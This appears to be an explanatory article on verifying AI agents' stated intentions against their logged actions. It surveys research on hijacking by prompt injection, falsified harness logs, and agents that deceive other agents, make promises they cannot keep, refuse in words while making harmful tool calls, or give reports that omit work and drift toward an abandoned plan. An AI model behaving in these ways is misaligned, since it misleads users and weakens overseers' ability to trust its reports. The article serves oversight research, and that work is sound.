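# Checking an AI agent's stated intent against what it does

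## What it means to check an agent's stated intent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or make purchases. Many agents write down what they are about to do, and most summarise the work when they finish. People act on these texts. A developer who gives a coding agent a job may read its summary, glance at the changes and move on. A merchant who receives an order from a shopping agent sees a message that a customer authorised it. Checking an agent's stated intent means comparing what it said with what it did. The comparison uses records, and how far it can be trusted depends largely on who wrote them.

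### The agent and its records

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the actions. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "delete the file at this path". The harness executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next reply. This loop repeats until the model produces a final message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the company that makes the Claude models, treats an agent as the model and the harness working together.

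The operator is the company or person running the agent, and normally holds whatever the harness records. An outside party is anyone, such as a merchant, website, auditor or regulator, who has to judge the agent without controlling it or its records.

A run can leave three records. Before acting, the agent may write a declaration of what it will do or what the act is for. During the run, the harness keeps an action log of the tool calls it executed. Afterwards, the agent writes a self-report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a September preprint on 5,851 sessions of real coding work, points out that the model writes the declaration and the self-report, while the harness writes the log as the calls happen. The log is therefore the natural record to check the other two against, especially since self-reports in those sessions referred to only about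 one action in eleven.

Even a log of the agent's actions may not show their outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A log can show that the harness sent the booking call without showing whether the reservation exists.

### Three meanings of "intent"

"Intent" can mean the request (what the user asked for), the declaration (what the agent says it will do) or the motive (why the agent does it). A check that works for one can be useless for another.

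Only the declaration can be compared directly with an action. If it names particular files, amounts or recipients, a program can check each item against the action log. With a vague declaration such as "I will tidy up the old logs", somebody must first decide which logs are old.

The request is usually a text too, and an operator can store it, but people rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who types "free up some space on the server" has not named a file, so a person or another model has to interpret whether a particular deletion fits the request. Asking the user to approve each step helps less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, list what the approver understood among the things that cannot be established even with every record. The intent gap is the difference between proving that a person authorised an act and proving that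 the person meant it.

An agent's motive is even harder to check, because nobody records it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes behaviour (what an agent does) from intent (what the behaviour is directed towards). It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats an intention as a commitment to a course of action that narrows later deliberation, and a desire as only a preference for some state. An agent's written declaration is not guaranteed to work as the kind of commitment Bratman describes, though it looks like one, because a model can write a plan and then produce tool calls that don't follow it.

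*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a definition from Ward and colleagues that is closer to a test. An agent intended an outcome if that outcome was the reason it chose one course over another. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway. Suppose an agent deletes log files, which frees disk space. If it would have left the files alone had the space been certain to become free anyway, it deleted them to free the space. If it would still have deleted them, it had another aim, perhaps to remove the trace of an error. The log of a single run cannot settle this because it doesn't show what the agent would have done under other conditions. An investigator can rerun the agent under changed conditions, but agents vary from run to run, so the results are evidence of a tendency.

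*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that inferring goals from behaviour works better for animals than for language models. An observer has a fair idea what a dog wants, but a model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, and one piece of behaviour then fits many explanations. According to the paper, the most convincing sign of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the speaker claims to believe. Conversation alone hardly ever provides one, because the talk is the only behaviour to observe. Agents with tools do provide such actions, which is a good reason to compare their stated intent with their logs, even for someone mainly concerned with motive.

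### Declarative and behavioural checks

A declarative check examines the statement itself. It can test whether the statement has the required form, has a valid signature, or fits the user's request or a policy. Because it can run before the agent acts, it can stop a bad action.

These checks rely heavily on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or message. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so two parties can confirm that they hold the same text by comparing hashes. A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message and that anyone with the matching public key can test. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

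A declarative check misses everything that happens after the statement. A common problem at that stage is prompt injection, in which text in the material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, redirects the agent. The model receives its instructions and this material together as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid and every cryptographic check passes while the agent carries out an attacker's instructions. A declaration of intent that the agent signed before it was hijacked would also pass.

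A behavioural check examines what happened, using the log, the changed state of the world or the agent's response to a test. It can catch the hijacked agent only if the hijacking led to an act that the evidence captured. A check based on the log or the changed state comes too late to prevent the act, and one based on a test shows only how the agent behaved in that test. Behavioural checks also can't establish motive, because an agent that keeps every behavioural rule while pursuing some other objective will pass, as Otsuka and colleagues note. Their report surveys about 80 sources, includes no experiment of its own, and leaves open whether any technical method could ever verify intent in the sense of motive.

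### Forty files declared, forty-three deleted

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent says it will delete 40 log files from a directory of 200 files, and lists the 40 by name. When it finishes, 157 files remain, so it has deleted 43, three more than it said it would.

D is the set of files the agent declared it would delete, and A is the set it deleted. One check tests whether every file in D is also in A. All 40 are, so the agent did everything it declared (D ⊆ A) and the check passes. A second check tests whether the declaration was complete, meaning that every file in A is also in D. Three are not, so the agent did something it hadn't declared (A ⊄ D) and the check fails.

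Financial auditors have long distinguished between these two. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the US regulator of company auditors, separates occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions took place, from completeness, meaning that the accounts include every transaction they should. In the example, the agent's declaration corresponds to the accounts. Comparing totals can't replace either check. If the agent had deleted 37 of the 40 declared files and three others, the total would have matched, but both checks would have failed.

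The evidence can also be too thin for a verdict. The harness may have logged 43 separate deletions, or a single command that deletes every file whose name matches a pattern. With the single command, the number of files deleted depends on what was in the directory when it ran. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether an action appears in a record at all and whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. The paper also shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, a log without file names can't identify the three extra files. Directory listings from before and after would identify them, but wouldn't show whether the agent or something else, such as a nightly clean-up job, removed them.

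Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts in such situations: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A single undeclared deletion, firmly tied to the agent, contradicts the claim that it deleted only what it declared, but supporting that claim takes evidence that would have captured every deletion the agent made. If the listing shows three extra files gone and nothing shows who removed them, the verdict should be undecidable. Zhao and colleagues prove results of this kind for a simplified model of agents and records, and say they have not tested the method.

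Neither check shows whether the user wanted the 40 files deleted. Those files may have included the only record of last month's failed payments. A failed completeness check shows that the agent departed from its declaration, but somebody still has to find out whether that did any harm, since the three extra files may have been empty duplicates that the user didn't want.

### Four questions for any check

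A check of an agent's stated intent should identify who wrote the declaration, who recorded the action, who compared the two, and what the comparison would miss. Zhao and colleagues similarly require that, before anyone gives a verdict on a claim about an agent, the claim must name its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records.

In the case of the deleted files, the agent wrote the list and the harness recorded the calls. If a script run by the operator compared the two, it would miss any file that the agent emptied without deleting. It would also miss files deleted by a program that the agent started, if the harness logs only the start. The comparison wouldn't show whether the user wanted the files deleted.

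The same questions apply to a more elaborate system. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes an "intent specification" that sets out the agent's goal and its forbidden actions. A wrapper around the tools issues a signed receipt for each call, with hashes of the inputs and the result, and small "audit agents" compare the receipts with the specification. The specification encodes what the deployer wants, so the audit agents are checking actions against a policy, not against anything the agent declared. An action that bypasses the wrapper goes unchecked, so the design depends on there being no way around it. In Gupta's own trial of 150 episodes, the mean detection time was 11.9 seconds, compared with 21.8 for simpler log monitoring. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives the false alarm rate as below 7 per cent in the text but 9 per cent in the results table. A more basic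 problem for an outside party is that the deployer can run every part of the system.

### Why the operator's log does not settle the matter

The action log is fairly good evidence for an operator checking its own agent, because the model did not write it. It is weaker evidence for a merchant or regulator, because it comes from the operator they are examining. Under the PCAOB standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and answers from company staff are not sufficient by themselves.

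Cryptography helps only in part. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit to one entry breaks the links that follow. An operator could still rewrite the whole chain, unless somebody else holds an earlier hash to compare it with. And no chain protects against an entry that was false or absent from the start. In *Hearsay*, a September 2026 preprint, Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by making a harness write false records as it ran. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

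Records can mislead without anyone meaning them to. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the widely used harness SWE-agent refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor its own refusal. Gaps from this or one related cause appeared in 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Such records were a minority, 33 of the 365 unaltered ones that Dai and colleagues examined, but nothing in a record showed whether it was among them. In all sixteen agent frameworks they audited, the harness was the only writer. (A language model did the auditing, and one from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.)

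Zhao and colleagues illustrate the general argument with two possible histories of the same month. In one, the agent sent three emails, each with proper approval. In the other, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, and its signatures verify in both, so no rule that uses only the log can distinguish them.

More logging by the same party does not remove this difficulty. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it does not specify which records are needed to verify a given claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, parameters and outcomes, with protection against tampering, so that "authorised parties" can reconstruct what happened, but many outside parties have no such authorisation.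 *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of how AI companions describe themselves, needed the operator's logs and source code, so its procedure can be used by operators and researchers with access, but not by users.

An outside party needs a record that neither the agent nor the team running it can write to. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway controlled by another team shows four emails where the agent's signed log shows three. This exposes the discrepancy but doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person could have sent it from the same account.

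## Whether agents carry out the moves, plans and promises they state

Comparing 40 declared files with 43 deleted ones is easy because the declaration is a list. Agents also announce a single next move, write out a plan of a dozen steps, or promise to keep a rule whatever happens. Researchers have compared all of these statements with what the agents then did. Reported mismatch rates range from under 1 per cent to well over half, partly because researchers interpret the statements differently.

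### The next move

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a June preprint, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other in a simulator. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played a separate run of 200 hands. Some agents had to reason step by step, write their conclusion on its own line (the word DECISION, then fold, check, call or raise), and end with the move in a structured format for the simulator to execute.

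The move declared in the tagged line differed from the executed move in 0.7 per cent of Haiku's decisions, 1.8 per cent of Flash-Lite's and 1.4 per cent of DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62 per cent of replies that contained the line, because the model sometimes ended its turn before writing it. The other 38 per cent had no declared move to compare, so a careful checker would count them separately and not as successes.

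Wang also tried a cruder method. A program searched the free-text reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the agent's conclusion. This method gave a mismatch of 26.4 per cent for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Flash-Lite. DeepSeek keeps its reasoning in a separate field, so the program had almost no text to search. But players mention moves they don't intend to make. If an agent writes "I should raise, though against a tighter opponent it would be best to call" and then raises, the program records a contradiction where there is none. The phrase search found a conclusion in only about half of Haiku's replies, so the two methods didn't cover quite the same decisions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty points between them. A high rate of agents acting against their own words can therefore depend on how the researchers extracted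 those words.

The low figures also need some caution, because the agent wrote the declaration and the move a line apart in one reply and learned nothing new in between. It also couldn't gain by announcing one move and making another, since the other players didn't see the announcement. Wang's result shows that a model can reliably copy its own conclusion, which is the minimum a checker would need.

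A further test covered the step before the declaration, in which the agent draws a conclusion from its reasons. Haiku had to write four labelled lines: its estimated chance of winning the hand (its equity), the pot odds, a rule, and its decision. Pot odds are the amount needed to call divided by the size of the pot after the call, so calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. The prompt's rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

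In one poker hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, restated its rule correctly, and declared a call because its hand was only of marginal strength. The rule required a raise. The agent then called, so checking its action against its declared move would have missed the departure from the rule. Wang found 218 such cases in Haiku's 1,928 fully legible decisions (11.3 per cent), and in all but one the agent played more cautiously than its stated rule allowed. Predicting Haiku's moves from its stated numbers and rule would therefore fail at least one time in nine, although the move it declared almost always matched the move it made.

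The failure depends partly on the prompt and partly on the model. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the failure rate fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent in a new run. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 3.1 per cent of its decisions.

### Announcements that other players act on

An agent has more reason to misstate its next move when others will respond to the statement. *When Agents Lie* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested three frontier models in six repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When agents broke their announcements, they had usually already written the contradictory move in their private plans. This was true of over 90 per cent of broken announcements in the conditions with the most deception, but each model's share varied with the conditions.

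These agents stated one intention publicly and a different one privately, then acted on the private one. A checker who saw only one statement would record either a broken promise or a plan faithfully carried out, depending on which one they saw. An operator can usually read both, but the other players, like most outside parties, see only the public statement.

Asking an agent for a private plan before its public one may itself encourage deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested this with a resource-gathering simulation in which agents talked freely and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Agents still deceived one another, most often when their goals were fully aligned. Deception appeared in 28.65 per cent of messages among these agents, compared with 21.65 per cent among competing agents and 19.31 per cent in mixed groups. Agents with shared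 goals have little to gain by deceiving one another, so calculated cheating is a poor explanation for the highest rate.

### A plan of several steps

An agent carrying out a plan learns things it didn't know when it wrote the plan. In the September 2026 preprint *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues measured how often agents keep to their plans anyway.

The set-up has a planner, an executor and a verifier. The planner is a language model that chooses one of four kinds of plan and writes out the steps. A predefined plan is fixed in advance, a sequential plan allows revision after each step, a hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and a search plan lists several candidates to try. The executor is the same model in the usual agent loop, choosing one action at a time. It receives the plan in its input, but no software makes it follow the plan.

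The verifier is an ordinary program with matching rules for each benchmark. It ignores any text in the plan that doesn't call for an action, looks for an action that matches each remaining step, and counts the plan as preserved only if it finds every step in the declared order, with or without extra actions in between. In terms of the deleted files, it checks whether the agent did everything it declared (D ⊆ A), but not completeness, which is whether the agent declared everything it did. An agent that carried out all six steps of its plan and also deleted a database would therefore pass.

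Oota and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The table shows the percentage of runs in which the verifier counted the plan as preserved, averaged over three repetitions, first for all plans and then by number of steps.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
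|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
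| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent "across three benchmarks", from the lowest ALFWorld figure to the highest Mind2Web figure. The range leaves out WebArena, where agents mostly did better, and Gemma's 12.1 per cent on SWE-bench falls outside it. The WebArena figures are also the least reliable, because the paper's text gives a different range for them (65.6 to 69.1 per cent) and much shorter average plans than its table does.

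Agents carry out longer plans in full less often, but this doesn't by itself show that they lose track of them, because each added step is another chance to fail. An agent with a constant 80 per cent chance of carrying out each step would carry out 41 per cent of four-step plans in full, 21 per cent of seven-step plans and 11 per cent of ten-step plans. On Mind2Web and SWE-bench, the drop from four or five steps to six or seven is close to what a constant chance per step would produce. On ALFWorld, Qwen and Gemma fell off faster than that, so the length of the plan may itself have made it harder to follow.

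The verifier's verdicts are uncertain. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and Oota and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the verifier and each person, and 0.35 between the two people. The verifier agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree on this task about whether an agent followed its plan.

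An agent can depart from its plan without doing any harm. Suppose it plans to look for a key in the drawer, then on the shelf, then in the cupboard, and finds it in the drawer. The verifier records a departure because the agent skipped two declared steps, even though it completed the task. The results imply that agents often succeeded after departing from their plans. DeepSeek completed 48.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks in this set-up but preserved its plan in only 27.4 per cent of runs. If both figures cover the same runs, it succeeded without keeping to its plan in at least a fifth of them. For Qwen, the minimum is three in ten.

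All of this comes from benchmarks, and not from everyday work of the kind Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied in real coding sessions.

### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each kind of plan, so that software rather than the model controlled the sequence of steps. With DeepSeek, the success rate on ALFWorld nearly doubled, from 0.48 to 0.92, while on SWE-bench Verified it went up only from 0.36 to 0.44.

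Those gains overstate how much an agent benefits from being held to the plan it declares. The higher figures come from applying the best kind of plan to every task, which the researchers could identify only by trying all four. When software enforced the kind of plan DeepSeek had declared, its success rate was 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.42 on SWE-bench. On WebArena it was 0.46, slightly below the 0.47 without enforcement. The best kind of plan on ALFWorld was search, which makes extra attempts by running several candidates and keeping the most promising. These extra attempts don't fully explain its advantage, because search also beat the best of three unplanned runs.

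The models were poor at choosing which kind of plan to declare. Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, and the original choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones. An agent can therefore follow its declared plan even when that plan suits the task no better than one picked at random.

An agent made to follow its plan in order may also fail to finish it. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans for ALFWorld had about 13 steps, of which it completed about 10 within its budget, and it completed the whole plan in 37 per cent of tasks. With sequential plans, all three models completed every step of every plan, but this is less impressive than it looks because the sequential executor can rewrite the rest of the plan after each step. A checker would need to keep the first version of such a plan, since an agent that can revise its plan as it goes can easily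 comply with the final version.

### Promises to follow a rule

In a standing promise, an agent says it will follow a policy without naming a particular act. A test of the promise checks whether the agent follows the policy later, in a situation the promise did not describe. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, while studying whether an agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model.

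In one study, researchers first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace scenario from one of twelve regulated fields, with a list of options, and challenged its choice. In some versions a manager pressured the agent, and in others someone argued that the rule didn't apply. A separate language model scored the strength of the original promise from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice broke the rule.

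All 5,760 runs scored 4 or 5 for commitment. In the standard set-up, GLM-5.3-Flash then broke the rule in 6.2 per cent of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5 per cent and Gemma 4 in 2.9 per cent. The agents kept their promises most of the time, but because they made one in every run, the promises could not be used to predict which runs would fail.

The gap between stated commitment and behaviour was clearest in Gemma. Its standard set-up included a written persona and invented memories of having resisted pressure. Without them, its compliance fell from 97.1 to 91.2 per cent, so it broke the rule about three times as often. Its stated commitment stayed at the top of the scale, so asking the agent would not have revealed the change.

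In this experiment, the model "acted" by naming an option in text, without making a tool call. Kang and colleagues therefore compared a general statement with a more specific one, and an agent with real tools might behave better or worse. They also used only one scenario per field and one judging model.

### Promises the agent cannot keep

Some promises that agents make are impossible to keep from the start. For example, a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't send a reminder on its own the next morning. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. The agent may lack a necessary tool, such as email, it may not be running at the promised time, or it may promise that a colleague will call when it can't reach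 one.

Such a promise can be checked without later evidence. In Tang and colleagues' system, a language model extracts promises from the agent's reply without knowing which tools the agent has. Fixed rules then compare what each promise requires with the agent's actual configuration, and another model looks for other faults, such as a claim to have set a reminder when the agent made no tool call to set one. The check can run before the user sees the reply.

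Researchers gave 293 requests to do something later to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about their environment, the models failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7 per cent. A newer and stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4 per cent, but the comparison is less reliable because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge and marked its own replies.

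The 45.9 per cent figure does not estimate how often users meet an empty promise, because Tang and colleagues wrote just over half of the requests from templates after finding no suitable ones in two large collections of chat logs. Across two versions of the assistant, the models failed on 51.7 per cent of the templated requests, compared with 26.2 per cent of those adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0 per cent of those from customer support. The checker also flags too many replies. If every flag that human annotators would dispute is a false alarm, the overall rate falls to 31.5 per cent, which is still high for a failure that a program can detect in advance.

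Agents that have a scheduler don't always use it to set the reminders they promise. Tang and colleagues found that agents made no scheduling call for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed one, after excluding replies that were really asking the user for details. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figure was 1.2 per cent. The test checked only the type of call, not its contents, so a reminder set for nine in the evening would count as keeping a promise to set one for nine in the morning.

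The small models' failures fell from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent when they were told plainly that they ran only when the user wrote, but a similar statement of facts made no difference once they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction never to promise what they hadn't scheduled removed most failures when they had no tools. With a scheduler, though, their rate of refusing requests they could have met rose by 8.8 percentage points. Rewriting only the flagged replies worked better, raising that rate by 0.8 points in the same setting. But rewriting removes the false promise without adding the missing call, so the user still gets no reminder.

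An operator can easily run this check because it knows which tools it gave the agent. A customer talking to a company's support agent usually can't see whether the agent has any way to pass on a complaint, so the customer has to trust its promise to do so.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can also say it won't do something but do it anyway. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), another October preprint, gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants or leaking an employee's medical records. The requests came in five languages, with and without social pressure, and the models had 21 ordinary office tools with simulated responses. A language model, o4-mini, classified each result from the final reply and the tool calls.

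Of 194,400 trials, 16,822 contained a substantive tool call. In 8.57 per cent of these, about 1,440 cases, the judge found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside a harmful call. These cases make up less than 1 per cent of all trials because the models made no tool call in most trials. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for about two in five of the cases. Llama-4-Scout had the highest rate, at half of its 272 trials with a substantive call. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they have no rate.

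The figure includes cases other than broken refusals. One model attempted to pay a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal, but it never said that it wouldn't pay, so the attempt didn't contradict its words. The judge also read the text from the end of the session, after the calls, so some of the "refusals" may be closer to false reports of what the agent had done than to statements of what it would do.

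It is uncertain how often there is a gap between what agents say they will do and what they do. One of the researchers labelled 83 of the Portuguese cases by hand and found that only two-thirds of the cases that o4-mini, the judge model, had put in this category belonged there. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 12.89 per cent, with an interval from 4.89 to 24.08, assuming the judge errs in the same way in every language. The evidence that the gap exists is stronger, because judge models from two other companies found it at similar rates in a shared sample.

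Bonás and colleagues then replayed the stored calls in a simulated company with invented employees and files. In 69 per cent of the cases where an agent refused or objected in its reply, its calls changed something in the simulated company. An auditor who read only the replies would have counted many of these cases as safe. Counting tool calls alone would have made some safe cases look unsafe, because some agents used their tools to alert the compliance department.

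### What makes a declaration testable

How much judgement it takes to compare a declaration with an agent's actions depends on the declaration's form. Two people labelling the replies in *Empty Commitments* reached a kappa of 0.94, while the two who judged whether agents had followed their plans reached 0.35. The tasks were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the first pair had exact definitions and a known list of tools, while the second had to decide whether a loosely worded step matched something the agent did. An operator who wants a usable check should ask for declarations in fixed fields, like Wang's DECISION line, rather than ask whether the agent intends to follow the rules, because all agents give the same answer to that question.

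A declaration should also cover only a short stretch of work. An agent with a dozen steps to complete will often have good reason to change its plan, and a checker then can't easily tell a sensible change from a broken commitment. Asking for a new declaration whenever the plan changes keeps each comparison short, provided the operator keeps the earlier versions.

The agent must also be able to do what it promises, which a program can check from the list of tools before it looks at any behaviour. If an agent promises to send a reminder tomorrow but has no scheduler, there is no need to wait to see whether the reminder arrives.

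These conditions favour very modest declarations. When an agent writes "call" and then calls, its statement is explicit, immediate and possible, but it tells an observer almost nothing that the action log wouldn't show a moment later. Such a declaration can prevent harm only if the harness holds the action back until a person or program has compared it with the declaration.

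## What an agent's report shows of the work it did

Most agents act without anyone pausing their actions to compare them with the stated intent, so users usually learn what happened from the agent's final message. That message may omit most of the work and may describe work that never happened. A program can count the omissions fairly easily, but finding false claims is harder, especially false claims about results.

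### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents on their own projects. The 5,851 sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83 per cent of them come from Claude Code. The researchers used scripts to compare the plan, log and report from each session, and a small language model to interpret the prose.

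Prose and tool calls can't be compared directly, so the scripts turned each record into a sequence of action types. There are six: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and helper agents) and OTHER. P is the sequence for the plan, L for the log and R for the report, and |P| is the number of items in P. LCS(P, L) is the length of their longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The three measures are:

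- Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to) / |L|
- Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 when it contains none. Omission is the share of logged actions that the report doesn't mention. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

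Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests (READ, WRITE, EXECUTE). The log shows READ, READ, EXECUTE, NETWORK, WRITE, but the agent reports READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. At most two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. If each of the three reported steps matches one logged action, the report leaves out two of the five actions, so omission is 2/5. The report has three steps in the same order as the plan and at most two in the same order as the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or +1/3.

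Each claim in this report is true by itself, because the agent did read, write and execute. But the agent ran the tests before it changed the file, so they didn't check the change. The report also omits that the agent fetched something from the network. The omission score gives that missing fetch the same weight as the second READ, although most users would care far more about the fetch.

### How much the reports left out

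In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports mentioned an average of 9.4 per cent of the actions. The figure is low largely because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Under the scoring rules, each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as a mention of one. A four-claim report on 59 actions could therefore score at most 7 per cent.

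Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of the list that was right with the share of the log it recovered. The average score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length affects this figure too, since a reader who correctly lists four actions out of 59 scores 0.13. The two results show that a report can't replace the log, but they don't show that agents conceal their work.

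Omissions in an agent's report were also only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove its code. In sessions where that happened, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the length of the session and the report.

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions where the researchers could extract a plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the planned steps, and mean divergence was 0.357. Divergence gives credit for partial completion and counts any WRITE as a match for any other, so these results are not necessarily better than the benchmark results, in which agents usually failed to carry out their whole plan.

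An agent's divergence from its plan did not predict whether the developer would later correct its code. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 1.35. An operator who raised an alarm whenever an agent left its plan would therefore learn little about which work needed fixing. However, the interval is also consistent with a modest effect, and later edits are a rough measure of quality because developers also rewrite sound code and overlook mistakes.

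### Whether reports drift back toward the plan

On average, the reports fitted the plan only slightly better than the log. Mean repair was 0.105, the median was zero, and the score was positive in 38.7 per cent of the 2,327 sessions with all three records. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548). Reports tended to fit the log when agents had followed their plans, but tended to fit the abandoned plan when agents had departed furthest from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with the work of Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people use plans as a resource while acting and make their actions look planned afterwards.

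Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. At zero divergence, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair can't be positive. In general, repair can't exceed divergence multiplied by |P|/|R|. In the example above, repair equals this limit of 1/3. The limit rises as an agent departs further from its plan, whatever the agent writes. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, which barely changed the result, but this adjustment doesn't remove the limit. Swapping reports between sessions would show how much of the correlation remains when reports are unrelated to their sessions.

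The drift may still be real, and it would matter to a checker who uses the plan to interpret the report. If it is real, a report that agrees with the plan would be poor evidence that the agent followed the plan.

### Reviews that agents claim to have completed

To tell brevity from misreporting, a checker needs a task where the agent must account for a fixed set of material. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) introduces such a test, OverclaimBench. Agents reviewed a collection of files and reported how they had scoped the review. The five tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on releasing payments software, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. Each collection was small enough for any of the eight proprietary models tested to take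 in at once.

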